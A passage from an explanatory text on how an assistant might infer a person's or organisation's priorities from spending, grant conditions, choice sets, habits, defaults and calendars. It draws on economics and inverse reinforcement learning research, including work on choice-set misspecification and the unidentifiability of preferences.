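The final equation is an example of *complementary slackness*, which Chan and colleagues use to describe the aims that fit a decision. Either the charity spends exactly the minimum on food, or the condition has a shadow price of zero.

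According to last year's accounts, the charity spent £500,000 on food, including £100,000 of unrestricted money that it added to the grant. It could have spent that £100,000 on advice instead, so the grant's condition did not limit its choice. The last pound was therefore worth the same to the charity in both services, which gives *a*/500,000 = *b*/300,000, or weights of 5 for food to 3 for advice.

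Suppose it had added nothing to food and spent all £400,000 of its free money on advice. It might have wanted to spend less on food, but it couldn't. We could then infer only that *a*/400,000 is no more than *b*/400,000, so food's weight is no greater than advice's.

An assistant might try to avoid the problem by deleting the grant and looking only at the free money. The table compares the results.

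| | £100,000 of free money added to food | No free money added to food |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, food and advice | £500,000 and £300,000 | £400,000 and £400,000 |
| Weights from total spending | 5 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| Weights after deleting the grant | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 |
| What the budget supports | 5 to 3 | Any ratio up to 1 to 1 |

Deleting the grant from the first budget makes the charity appear to care more about advice than food, even though it gave food more weight. Deleting it from the second makes food look worthless to the charity. Counting the whole budget is also wrong in the second case, because it treats an upper limit as an estimate.

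An upper limit may still be enough to support a recommendation. In the second budget, the charity values a case at four parcels or more, whether or not its aims are logarithmic. If a donor offers another £10,000 without conditions, the first few pounds should go to advice, where they would do at least as much good as on parcels.

Some grants change a unit cost instead of setting a minimum. If a funder paid half the price of every parcel, a parcel would cost the charity £12.50, and a £100 case would cost as much as eight parcels. The same equal-value condition would then imply that one more case was worth eight parcels, not four. So the assistant needs to know the grant's terms as well as its size.

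### Money that stays where it lands

The weights of 5 to 3 depend on the charity treating a pound of grant money and a pound of free money as interchangeable. Research on governments suggests that organisations often don't do this. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reviews studies of American local governments, which found that an extra dollar of residents' income raised public spending by two to five cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by 30 cents to a dollar. In the standard theory, the grant should have had no more effect than the income, because the government could have returned the money to residents by cutting taxes. The economist Arthur Okun called this the *flypaper effect* because money seems to stick where it hits.

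Part of the effect could come from how funders choose whom to support. Places that already want better roads may win more road grants, so their high spending may not result from the grants. When the economist Brian Knight allowed for this in a study of US highway grants, he could rule out that every grant dollar became an extra dollar of road spending, but he could not rule out a smaller flypaper effect. Similarly, the charity may have applied for a food grant because it cared about food.

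Inman describes four studies that give better evidence, because they look at changes in funding that had little to do with local wishes. Swedish municipalities that qualified for extra aid by narrowly passing a threshold for population loss spent all of it and gave no tax relief. American states spent about 40 cents of each dollar of windfall tax revenue, compared with three cents of each extra dollar of income. They also spent about 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with tobacco companies on tobacco control. But in American school districts, extra aid raised spending by its full amount in the first year and no longer raised it after three years.

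Later evidence also suggests that the flypaper effect is mainly short-run, as Helm and Stuhler conclude in *The Dynamic Response of Municipal Budgets to Revenue Shocks*. They studied census corrections that changed how much money German municipalities received. Spending took up to five years to adjust to a gain, and taxes took more than a decade.

If the grant was sticky, part of it raised the charity's food spending above what the charity would have chosen with £800,000 of free money. If the whole grant stuck, the charity divided only its free money according to its priorities, and the weights would be 1 to 3. If half stuck, it treated £600,000 as free and gave £300,000 of that to each service, so the weights would be equal. The same accounts therefore fit any weights from 1 to 3 up to 5 to 3, and leaving the grant out of the calculation is right only if all of it stuck.

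Most of these studies compare public spending with tax cuts rather than one service with another, and a charity has no taxpayers to repay. Inman reports that the effect was strong in large New York school districts and roughly absent in smaller ones, so it's hard to say how much of a small charity's grant would stick. Weights of 5 to 3 are a safer inference if the charity has held the grant for ten years than if it received it last spring.

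### When the assistant has the wrong list of options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a machine is wrong about what someone could have chosen. In its opening example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

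The robot in their model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes. If *C* is the choice set and *r*(*c*) is how good option *c* is under some hypothesis about the person's aims, the probability of choosing *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β*r*(*c*)) / (sum of exp(β*r*(*c*′)) over every option *c*′ in *C*)

A higher β means the person picks the best option more reliably. The robot calculates the probability of the observed choice under each hypothesis and shifts its belief towards the hypotheses that made that choice more likely.

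For example, suppose the robot starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer value for money or flashy packaging. Under either hypothesis, her favourite packet scores 2 and the other scores 1, with β = 1. If she could see both packets, the probability of her purchase was 27% if she wanted value and 73% if she liked the packaging, so the robot should become 73% confident that she likes the packaging. If she could see only one packet, she was certain to buy it under either hypothesis, so the robot should stay at 50%.

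Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, according to how the robot's assumed list of options differs from the real list and whether the person could have chosen the best option on either list. They leave out cases in which the person picks an option missing from the robot's list, since that choice would show that the list was wrong.

The experimenters tested each class with simulated people and robots on four 20-by-20 grids. Some squares contained lava, and one corner was the goal. The simulated person wanted to reach the goal quickly and avoid lava, and demonstrated the best route from their own choice set. The robot was given the goal's value but had to infer how much the person cared about avoiding lava and saving time. For each class, the experimenters drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid.

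They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot then served the person's true aims than a robot that had interpreted the same route with the correct choice set. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Class | Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
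| A3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real ones, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real ones, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the errors often made no difference to how well the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, although reaching the goal was worth only 2.

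These disasters can occur when the person picks the best of several bad options, but the robot's list of options contains only better ones. In one case, the person had only poor routes available and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the even worse route and included shorter, safer ones that weren't available. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when they wanted a short walk with as little lava as possible.

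A borrower could be misread in the same way. Suppose banks have refused a woman a loan, and her only offers charge 300% and 400% interest a year. She takes the 300% loan. Her assistant doesn't know about the refusals or the 400% offer, and believes she could also have borrowed at 10% or 25%. It starts with even odds on whether she dislikes or likes paying interest, and counts every 100 percentage points as one unit, with β = 1. With the correct options, it would be 73% confident that she dislikes interest. With the options it believes she had, it becomes 97% confident that she likes it.

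Errors in classes A1 and A2 cancel out on average if the person chooses the same option from either list and each list in a pair is equally likely to be the real one, with the other assumed. The average regret is then zero if swapping the real and assumed lists turns a gain into an equal loss.

An assistant shouldn't assume that its principal knew about all the options it knows about. It may know every broadband tariff on the market, while its principal has heard of three. In that case, its errors will mostly be options it wrongly thinks the principal considered, including some the principal would have preferred.

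Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes class B3 less likely. The benefit can be small. If the borrower's assistant added the 400% offer to its list, it would still be 90% confident that she likes paying interest. The experiments also used randomly drawn choice sets, which Freedman and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They make a more useful suggestion that the robot could look for choices that seem implausible given its list, and check the list with the person. Almost nobody enjoys paying interest, so the assistant should suspect that it has missed something.

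### Inferring limits from decisions

An assistant that knows what its principal wants can sometimes work out which options were unavailable. Inverse optimisation can do this by taking the aims as known and solving for the limits on the principal's choices. In a linear problem, the best decision always lies on at least one limit. Chan and colleagues describe a method that starts with a rough estimate of the limits and adjusts the nearest one until it passes through the observed decision.

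*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method for finding the limits that make the observed behaviour most likely. Suppose the assistant knows that the borrower dislikes interest. If it assumes that all four loans were available, her choice has a probability of only about 3% under the formula. If it assumes that the two cheap loans were unavailable, the probability rises to 73%, so missing options are a good explanation for her choice.

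The weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the principal's aims. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of aims and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Methods for inferring constraints therefore generally assume that the aims are known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

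Suppose the food charity buys its parcels from local farms at £25 each, although a wholesaler would supply the same food for £20. A grant condition might require local suppliers, or the trustees might want to support local farms. The purchases fit both explanations. If an unrestricted donation arrives, the assistant should suggest the wholesaler if the grant condition was the reason for buying locally, but not if the trustees want to support local farms.

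Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022) point out in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* that a suitable set of constraints can make any decision the best one, so an observer who can invent constraints freely can explain any choice. They reduce this freedom by learning from rejected decisions as well as accepted ones. They apply this method to radiotherapy, where a planner proposes a treatment and a cancer specialist accepts it or sends it back. Most of the accepted plans broke at least one of the written guidelines, and specialists can also reject plans that meet them all. An assistant could similarly look in a charity's minutes for budgets that the trustees turned down, and shouldn't assume that people follow the written rules.

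Rejected budgets don't fully establish which options the trustees had, because trustees may reject a plan that they could have carried out but disliked. Chan and colleagues describe a way to estimate the aims and the size of the limits together in some linear problems, by choosing the combination closest to a prior estimate. Whether a choice is attributed to a constraint or a preference then depends heavily on that prior estimate.

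Even when the assistant knows about a binding limit, it can't tell from the principal's choice how much the principal wanted to exceed it. The shortage of advisers had this effect when the charity could handle only 3,000 cases. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that binding limits generally do. The charity's grant sets a minimum instead of a maximum, so it hides how little the charity might value food.

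Many limits are also less absolute than they look. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which nobody may break, from soft ones, which can be broken for a penalty. A lease with an exit fee is a soft constraint. Suppose a tenant with six months left could save £100 a month, or £600 in total, by moving to a similar flat. If leaving costs £900, staying is no evidence that she prefers her present flat. If it costs £200, she is giving up £400 to stay, so she probably likes the flat or hates moving. The assistant should record the cost of leaving instead of marking the rent as fixed.

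### Checking the choice set

The simplest check is to ask for documents that commit the principal to spending, such as a household's leases, loan agreements and court orders, or an organisation's contracts and grant letters. The assistant needs to know how much each one requires the principal to spend, on what, and until when, and what it would cost to end the commitment early. Documents can't show which options the principal overlooked, so the assistant should also ask about specific alternatives, such as "Did you know the wholesaler sells the same food for £20?"

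A principal's choices after a limit ends give stronger evidence. Suppose the food grant expires without replacement, leaving the charity with £400,000 of free money. If its aims are logarithmic with weights of 5 to 3, it should move £150,000 from advice to food, spending £250,000 on food and £150,000 on advice. If it instead keeps spending £100,000 of its free money on food and £300,000 on advice, the grant had probably been raising food spending, and the true weights are closer to 1 to 3.

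The charity might instead look for new money. *When the Money Stops* (Jaaidane and Larribeau, 2025) found that French towns that lost a grant after a 2017 reform replaced it, on average, with local tax revenue. If the charity launches an appeal for food parcels as soon as its grant ends, the appeal is also evidence that it cares about food.

The first budget after a change may be misleading, because organisations take time to adjust. Helm and Stuhler found that German municipalities adjusted faster to losing money than to gaining it, so a budget may settle sooner after a grant expires than after a condition is lifted. An assistant that can't wait can ask the director how the charity would divide £800,000 without conditions. An answer close to £500,000 for food would support the weights of 5 to 3, and one close to £200,000 would suggest that the grant money had stayed where the funder directed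 it.

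## Allowing for habit, defaults and mistakes

A charity may divide its money in roughly the same way as last year because nobody reconsidered the split, even though it was free to change it. An assistant that treats such a budget as a fresh choice may attribute priorities to the charity that nobody there holds.

### How slow adjustment hides a target

Suppose the food charity also had £800,000 the year before, and spent £520,000 of it on food and £280,000 on advice. It then raised advice to £300,000 and cut food to £500,000. If it moved straight to the split it wanted, £300,000 was its target for advice. But organisations often go only part of the way in one year. In a *partial adjustment* model, a budget closes a fraction *k* of the gap to its target *T* each year:

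this year's budget = last year's budget + *k* × (*T* − last year's budget)

An observer who knows *k* can find the target by dividing this year's rise by *k* and adding the result to last year's budget. The table shows the target for three values of *k*. The last two columns assume that the charity's aims are logarithmic and that the food grant makes no difference.

| *k* | Target for advice | Food weight divided by advice weight | Parcels it would give up for one more case |
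|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £380,000 | 1.11 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | £320,000 | 1.50 | 4.4 |
| 1 | £300,000 | 1.67 | 4 |

The figure of four parcels per case therefore assumes that *k* is 1, because the equal-value condition holds only once a charity has reached its target. At *k* = 0.2, the last pound spent on advice is worth about one and a half times as much to the charity as the last pound spent on food, so it should put an unrestricted £10,000 into advice.

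If the target stayed the same, we could calculate *k* from a third budget, because each year's rise would be 1 − *k* times the previous one. If the advice budget went up to £316,000 the following year, the rises would be £20,000 and £16,000, which gives a *k* of 0.2 and a target of £380,000. But budget totals alone rarely show whether this is what happened, because the same three budgets also fit a charity that adjusts at once and raised its target from £300,000 to £316,000, perhaps because advisers' pay went up.

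The classic evidence of inertia in budgets comes from the US government. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966), Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky found that simple, stable rules could reproduce the budget decisions for more than half of the non-defence agencies. In a typical rule, an agency asked for a fixed percentage of what Congress had given it the year before, and Congress granted a fixed percentage of the request, apart from random variation. If an agency always asks for 10% more than it last received and always gets 95% of its request, its budget grows by 4.5% a year, or 55% in ten years. An observer might conclude that the agency's work had become a higher priority, even though nobody had compared it with anything else. The percentages may still be some evidence of priorities, since Congress could have granted a higher percentage to agencies it favoured. They would be better evidence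 than the size of an agency's budget, which also depends on where it started.

### Defaults and equal splits

Sometimes an employer or supplier makes the first choice, and the principal only has to leave it alone. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied automatic enrolment in a 401(k) plan, a pension account that many American employers offer. Participation was significantly higher under automatic enrolment. Many participants hired under it also kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments, a combination that few employees hired earlier had chosen.

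The earlier recruits' choices make it hard to believe that this contribution rate and these investments suited the later recruits unusually well, but an observer who saw only the later recruits would infer that they did. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice. An employee who never got round to the form has expressed no view about the fund, while one who took the default as a recommendation made a decision that depended on the belief that the employer had picked something suitable.

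An assistant can create the same problem for itself. If it drafts the charity's budget each year from the previous one and the director approves the draft, the approvals will look like evidence for whatever priorities the draft already contained.

People also tend to spread money evenly over the options in front of them. Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix* describes research published in 2001 by economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showing that pension savers' investments depend heavily on the mix of funds in their plan. In the simplest version of this habit, the *1/n rule*, a saver offered *n* funds puts an equal share into each.

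The 1/n rule can badly distort the measure of risk tolerance that Yu and colleagues inferred from portfolios. Suppose bonds carry no risk, and shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their formula then gives an inferred risk tolerance *r* of 0.8 times the fraction of the money in shares. The table shows what an observer would infer about a saver who follows the rule in three different plans.

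| Funds in the plan | Money in shares | Inferred *r* |
|---|---|---|
| One share fund and four bond funds | 20% | 0.16 |
| One share fund and one bond fund | 50% | 0.40 |
| Five share funds and one bond fund | 83% | 0.67 |

The same saver would seem about four times as tolerant of risk in the last plan as in the first.

Savers don't always follow the rule in this form. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, which uses records from more than 570,000 participants in 639 plans, found that people often divide their contributions evenly among the funds they choose, which may be only a few of those available. According to the study, this can be a rational way to invest. For these savers, the choice of funds is probably better evidence of their attitude to risk than the exact percentages.

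The way a firm is divided into units may affect how it splits its budget, just as a menu of funds may affect how an investor splits savings. Firms with several businesses tend to subsidise divisions that do badly with money from those that do well, and earlier researchers blamed conflicts of interest between headquarters and the divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the subsidies reflect a more general tendency to spread money evenly. If they are right, an observer could be wrong to infer from the subsidies that headquarters favours its weakest businesses or has given in to their lobbying.

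The food charity could produce this effect just by changing its spreadsheet. If its trustees split £800,000 evenly between food and advice, advice gets £400,000. If the spreadsheet lists debt advice and housing advice separately, an even split across the three lines gives advice about £533,000. An assistant should check whether the number of lines has changed before it concludes that advice has become more important to the trustees.

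### Separating habit from preference

New joiners have no earlier choice to keep, so comparing them with existing members can show how much habit matters. The economist Ben Handel describes such a comparison in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). He studied two groups of about 1,500 employees who were almost identical demographically. One group joined in the year when premiums for comprehensive health insurance rose, and the other had joined the year before. At the higher price, the new joiners were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance than the earlier group, many of whom already had it and would keep it if they did nothing.

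If an observer took both groups' plans as free choices, the earlier joiners would appear to worry much more about medical bills. Since the groups were so similar, inertia is a far better explanation. Using a model that allowed for employees' health risks and their dislike of risk, Handel estimated that inertia cost them an average of $2,032 a year. That figure depends on the model, unlike the difference between the two groups. An observer who assumed that everyone had picked the best plan would have to invent some hidden benefit of the old plans to explain the loss.

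Some of this inertia may be a dislike of paperwork, which is a kind of preference. But if an assistant can fill in the forms itself, the paperwork is no longer a reason to stay. The assistant shouldn't assume that someone who never switched plans wants to keep the old one.

For a single person, the nearest equivalent is an event that forces a new choice. Suppose Maya, the nurse with the takeaways, has paid for a streaming service for two years, and it shuts down. If she subscribes to a competitor the same evening, she probably valued the service, but if she never replaces it, habit probably explains many of the payments. An organisation faces a similar choice when a funder asks it to justify its whole budget from scratch. The new choice may also follow a default, so the assistant should check how the options were presented.

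A windfall can also help, because last year's budget did not allocate it. Suppose the food charity receives £50,000 without conditions. If it adjusts at once and wants to spend £5 on food for every £3 on advice, it should put £18,750 of the windfall into advice. If it adjusts slowly and really wants advice to have 47.5% of its budget, as in the first row of the earlier table, its target for advice is now £403,750. Its current spending on advice is so far below this that it should put the whole £50,000 there. This test works only if the charity divides new money more freely than old.

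Cuts can provide the same kind of evidence if they are uneven. A charity that cuts every budget line by 10% might want to keep its present shares, or its trustees might have been avoiding an argument. If it protects advice and cuts food, that is some evidence it values the last pound spent on advice more than the last pound spent on food. An emergency cut is weaker evidence, because it may fall on whatever the charity can stop paying for soonest, such as staff whose contracts are about to end.

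### Habits that express a considered policy

Some people follow a habit because they thought about it and decided it was a good rule. The charity's director might move money into advice slowly because new advisers take a year to train and a sudden cut in parcels would leave families without food. The low value of *k* would then be deliberate. An assistant that correctly worked out the £380,000 target but proposed moving the remaining £80,000 at once would still give the director bad advice.

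Equal splits can be sensible too. In standard investment theory, the best portfolio depends heavily on each asset's expected return, which is very hard to estimate. An investor who divides money evenly avoids relying on bad estimates and may lose little by doing so. Similarly, someone who gives a tenth of every pay packet to charity may have chosen a fixed rule to avoid being swayed by each month's temptations. Those donations aren't weak evidence of the person's values just because they don't make a new decision every month.

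A habit's history helps show which kind it is. If the trustees' minutes record a discussion of the five-to-three split, and the trustees kept it at a later review, it is probably a policy. It also helps to know whether the principal drops a habit when the reason for it no longer applies. A gym payment that continues for a year after the member moves to another city is probably not a policy.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify mistakes

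All these checks rely on assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Handel's comparison, for example, shows that existing employees choose differently from new ones, but calling the difference a loss requires a view about which plan was better for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't avoid such assumptions.

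They describe a person using two components. A *reward function*, *R*, assigns a value to each action in each situation. A *planner*, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and errors. The result is a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

*p*(*R*) = π

The partial adjustment model has the same structure, since *k* describes how the charity decides and *T* describes what it wants. A charity that adjusts quickly towards a target of £300,000 and one that adjusts slowly towards £380,000 both raise advice spending by the same amount.

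Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy is compatible with any values. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no values unless the observer also assumes something about how that person makes decisions.

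Each row of the table perfectly explains Maya's record of twenty takeaways and £100 saved each month, as well as anything else she would do.

| How she decides | What she values |
|---|---|
| Well when rested, badly when tired | The deposit for a flat, and a few takeaways |
| As if her values were the reverse of what they are, with the same lapses when tired | The exact opposite of the values above |
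| She does the same things whatever she values | Nothing |
| She does whatever is worth most to her at that moment | Doing exactly what she does |
| She does whatever is worth least to her at that moment | Doing anything except what she does |

The rows would lead to very different advice. Under the first, the assistant should help Maya save, while under the second it should help her move further from owning a flat. Under the fourth, she already does the right thing every time.

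This problem is worse than the ambiguity in the charity's weights. The charity's budgets at different unit costs could narrow the range of possible weights, but no new situation can separate these five explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Forecasts therefore don't depend on which explanation is correct, and an assistant that only needs to predict whether Maya will run out of money before payday can use any row.

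The first row seems much more natural than the others, and one might hope to justify choosing it because it is simpler. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

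1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Maya can reproduce her policy by running one on the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the last three rows can be built from her policy by adding a few short instructions. These rows are therefore close to the simplest explanations possible.
3. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, one to the planner and one to the reward function. It is therefore about as simple as the first.

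The argument holds only for a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is considerably more complex than those in the last three rows. It would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The third step doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

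An assistant that knows nothing about the planner can't protect itself by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. This is the worst case across all possible values, including absurd ones, so it is a reason to make assumptions about people, but it doesn't mean assistants will fail them this badly.

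### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

A few modest assumptions rule out most of the table. If Maya doesn't systematically pursue the opposite of what she wants, we can drop the second and fifth rows. If she cares about things such as meals, rest and a home, and not about performing particular actions for their own sake, we can also drop the third and fourth. The first row remains, but the assistant still has to work out how many of the takeaways were mistakes. It might trust the plans she makes when rested, but that assumption is more controversial, as the conflict between her Sunday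 plans and her Thursday orders showed.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She might want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and staying in is consistent with either of these opposite aims. If she stayed in because her cards gave her good odds, she wants the money. If she stayed in because she inferred from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand, she wants him to win. An assistant can't inspect the director's reasoning directly, but minutes or a draft budget with comments may record why the charity made a choice. The assistant still has to assume that the recorded reasons were the real ones.

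### What goes wrong when the assumptions are false

An assistant may make the wrong assumptions about how people decide. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of such assumptions a *behavioural model*, and argue that it will almost always be partly false. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. Most methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips, but real errors follow patterns. For example, people give extra weight to rewards that are close in time, and many are more averse to risk than standard models assume.

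A false model can produce unjustified confidence. Suppose a man has paid £12 a month for an app for two years, and his assistant starts with even odds on whether the app is worth the money to him. The assistant assumes that he decides afresh each month, and uses the formula that Freedman and colleagues used for choices with occasional mistakes. If the better option, keeping or cancelling, scores one point more than the other and β = 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that he keeps the app each month when it is worth the money, and a 27% chance when it isn't.

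If the assistant treated every payment as a deliberate decision, it would be 73% confident after one payment that he values the app. After 24 payments, the odds would be more than 26 billion to one. But if he thinks about the subscription in only one month out of twenty, on average, and otherwise lets it renew, the correct confidence after 24 payments is about 64%.

More data makes this kind of error worse, because each renewal adds to the false confidence. Skalse and Abate therefore work out exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about their aims. The practical question is whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small or large error in the inferred aims.

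More accurate models of how people choose do help in inferring their aims. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), which used several models from behavioural psychology. False models led to large errors, and making the models more accurate reduced those errors. Another option is to first learn from data how people choose, then use the result to infer their aims. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

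If the assistant understands someone's mistakes well enough, it can learn things from them that it couldn't learn from perfect choices. Suppose one person, who never makes mistakes, picks noodles over a burger at the same price on all 100 evenings. The assistant can tell that they prefer noodles, but not by how much. Another person picks noodles on 73 evenings and burgers on 27. If the formula describes this person and β is 1, noodles score about one point more than burgers, so the assistant can use their slips to estimate the strength of the preference. But it has to know β from somewhere else, because if β were 2, the same record would imply a difference of only half a point.

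## Reading calendars and staffing

A calendar, like a bank statement, records how someone divided a scarce resource. As with the taxis and inhalers, the use that takes the most hours may not be the one that matters most. But time differs from money in ways that make calendars harder to interpret.

### How time differs from money

Everyone has 24 hours a day, so an assistant doesn't have to adjust for how much time a person has, as it must with money. But some people give up more potential income than others when they spend an hour on something.

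People also can't save time. The food charity's director can leave £2,000 unspent in August and use it in November, but she can't save a quiet afternoon for a busier month. If she spends that afternoon tidying old files, an assistant can infer only that she had nothing better to do. If she tidies them in the week before a grant deadline, either the files matter to her or she is putting off the application. An assistant should therefore compare activities within the same week and give more weight to busy weeks than to quiet ones.

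Other people decide much of what goes on a leader's calendar. Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School, interviewed in IESE Business School's *Time check* (2019), recalls new chief executives complaining that "every constituency wants a piece of my time". He adds that people who get less of a leader's time may conclude that the leader cares less about them. So the director might have lunch with a trustee mainly to avoid offending him.

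One hour can also serve several purposes. If the trustee is an old friend, the lunch is both work and pleasure, and the calendar entry doesn't show how much of the hour to count as each.

### What an hour costs

Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats a household as a small factory that combines time and goods to produce what its members want. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, and sleeping takes a bed and a night. In the simplest version of his theory, the full cost of an activity is

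*c* = *p* + *w* × *t*

where *p* is the cost of the goods, *t* is the number of hours the activity takes, and *w* is what the person could have earned in an hour. A three-hour play with a £30 ticket costs £75 for someone who could earn £15 an hour, and £210 for someone who could earn £60. This full cost can replace the unit cost in the equal-value condition.

Becker combines time and money into one budget because people can turn time into money by working longer. His theory predicts that when people's pay rises, they will use less time and more goods. For example, a mother whose time becomes more valuable may take a job, cook with prepared food and pay for a nursery.

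Suppose two parents, Leila and Joe, each have a small child who needs 30 hours of care a week, and a nursery charges £15 an hour. Leila could earn £60 an hour, so she works and pays the nursery. Joe could earn £10 an hour, so he stays at home. Someone who compared their calendars might think Joe cares more about looking after his child.

Let *e* be how much more an hour of care is worth to a parent when they provide it themselves. By staying at home, Leila would lose £60 an hour in pay and save £15 in fees, so her choice shows only that her *e* is less than £45. Joe loses £10 and saves £15, so his choice shows only that his *e* is more than −£5. They would make the same choices if *e* were £30 for both of them, or even if it were £40 for Leila and zero for Joe.

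These limits assume that an hour is worth what the parent could earn in it, which may be wrong for someone who can't choose their working hours. Becker estimated that commuters valued their time at about 40% of their average hourly earnings, though he relied on many assumptions and wasn't sure why the figure was so low. At 40%, Leila's hour would be worth £24, and the upper limit on her *e* would fall from £45 to £9.

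### Time spent and time enjoyed

Kahneman and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, asked 909 employed women to divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they had felt during each one. The method is meant to reduce memory errors, and its results closely matched those of studies that asked people about their feelings throughout the day.

The Washington Times (2004) reported that intimate relations scored highest for positive feelings, at 5.10 on a scale from 0 to 6, followed by socialising, at 4.59. Commuting scored lowest, at 3.45. The women spent an average of 1.6 hours a day commuting and 0.2 hours on intimate relations, but this doesn't mean commuting mattered eight times as much to them.

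People commute because they want the job at one end and the home at the other, so a long commute is better evidence that someone values the job or the home than that they value the journey. If a man turns down a comparable job nearer his house, he probably values something about his present job enough to justify the extra travel. An assistant would help him by finding a faster train, even though this would shorten one of the largest items in his calendar.

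The ratings are not a complete guide to priorities either. Norbert Schwarz, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times that time with their children gave women "some of their best moments and also some of their worst moments". A mother who was miserable while getting a toddler to bed may still think that was the most important thing she did that day. Her ratings are evidence about one part of her wellbeing, but not about what she thinks is worth doing even when it is unpleasant.

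An average rating also doesn't measure the value of another hour, since someone who loves seeing friends may already see them as often as she wants.

### Chief executives' diaries

Chief executives might seem unusually free to spend their working time on their own priorities. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 of them between 2006 and 2018, recording each person's time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management* (Moore, 2018) reports that they averaged 62.5 hours of work and about 37 meetings a week.

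The executives set an agenda at the start of each quarter, so the researchers could compare their stated priorities with their diaries. On average, they spent 43% of their time advancing the agenda, about 36% (more than 22 hours a week) reacting to events inside or outside the company, and 11% on routine duties such as board meetings. The share spent on the agenda varied a lot, and Moore reports that those who spent the most time on it felt better about how they used their time. This suggests that the others still cared about their agendas, though 27 people is a small sample.

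In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. For one week, interviewers phoned each executive or their assistant every morning to ask about the day's plans, and every evening to ask what had happened. They recorded 42,233 activities, noting each one's type, how long it lasted, whether it was planned, and who took part.

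These executives spent only 4% of their time on emergencies and cancelled just under 10% of planned activities. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the diaries largely reflect conscious planning. This is consistent with the 36% in the smaller study, because an executive can react to a problem that isn't an emergency. A complaint from a large customer on Monday might lead to a planned meeting on Thursday. An assistant that counted every scheduled meeting as the executive's own priority would misread that one.

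To compare so many diaries, Bandiera and colleagues used an algorithm that looks for activities that tend to occur in the same diaries. They had it find two patterns and treat each diary as a mixture of them. In the "manager" pattern, executives visit factories and meet production staff or suppliers, often one at a time. In the "leader" pattern, they hold larger meetings with other senior executives and people from several departments. Each executive gets an index from 0 (pure manager) to 1 (pure leader), and the average was 0.36.

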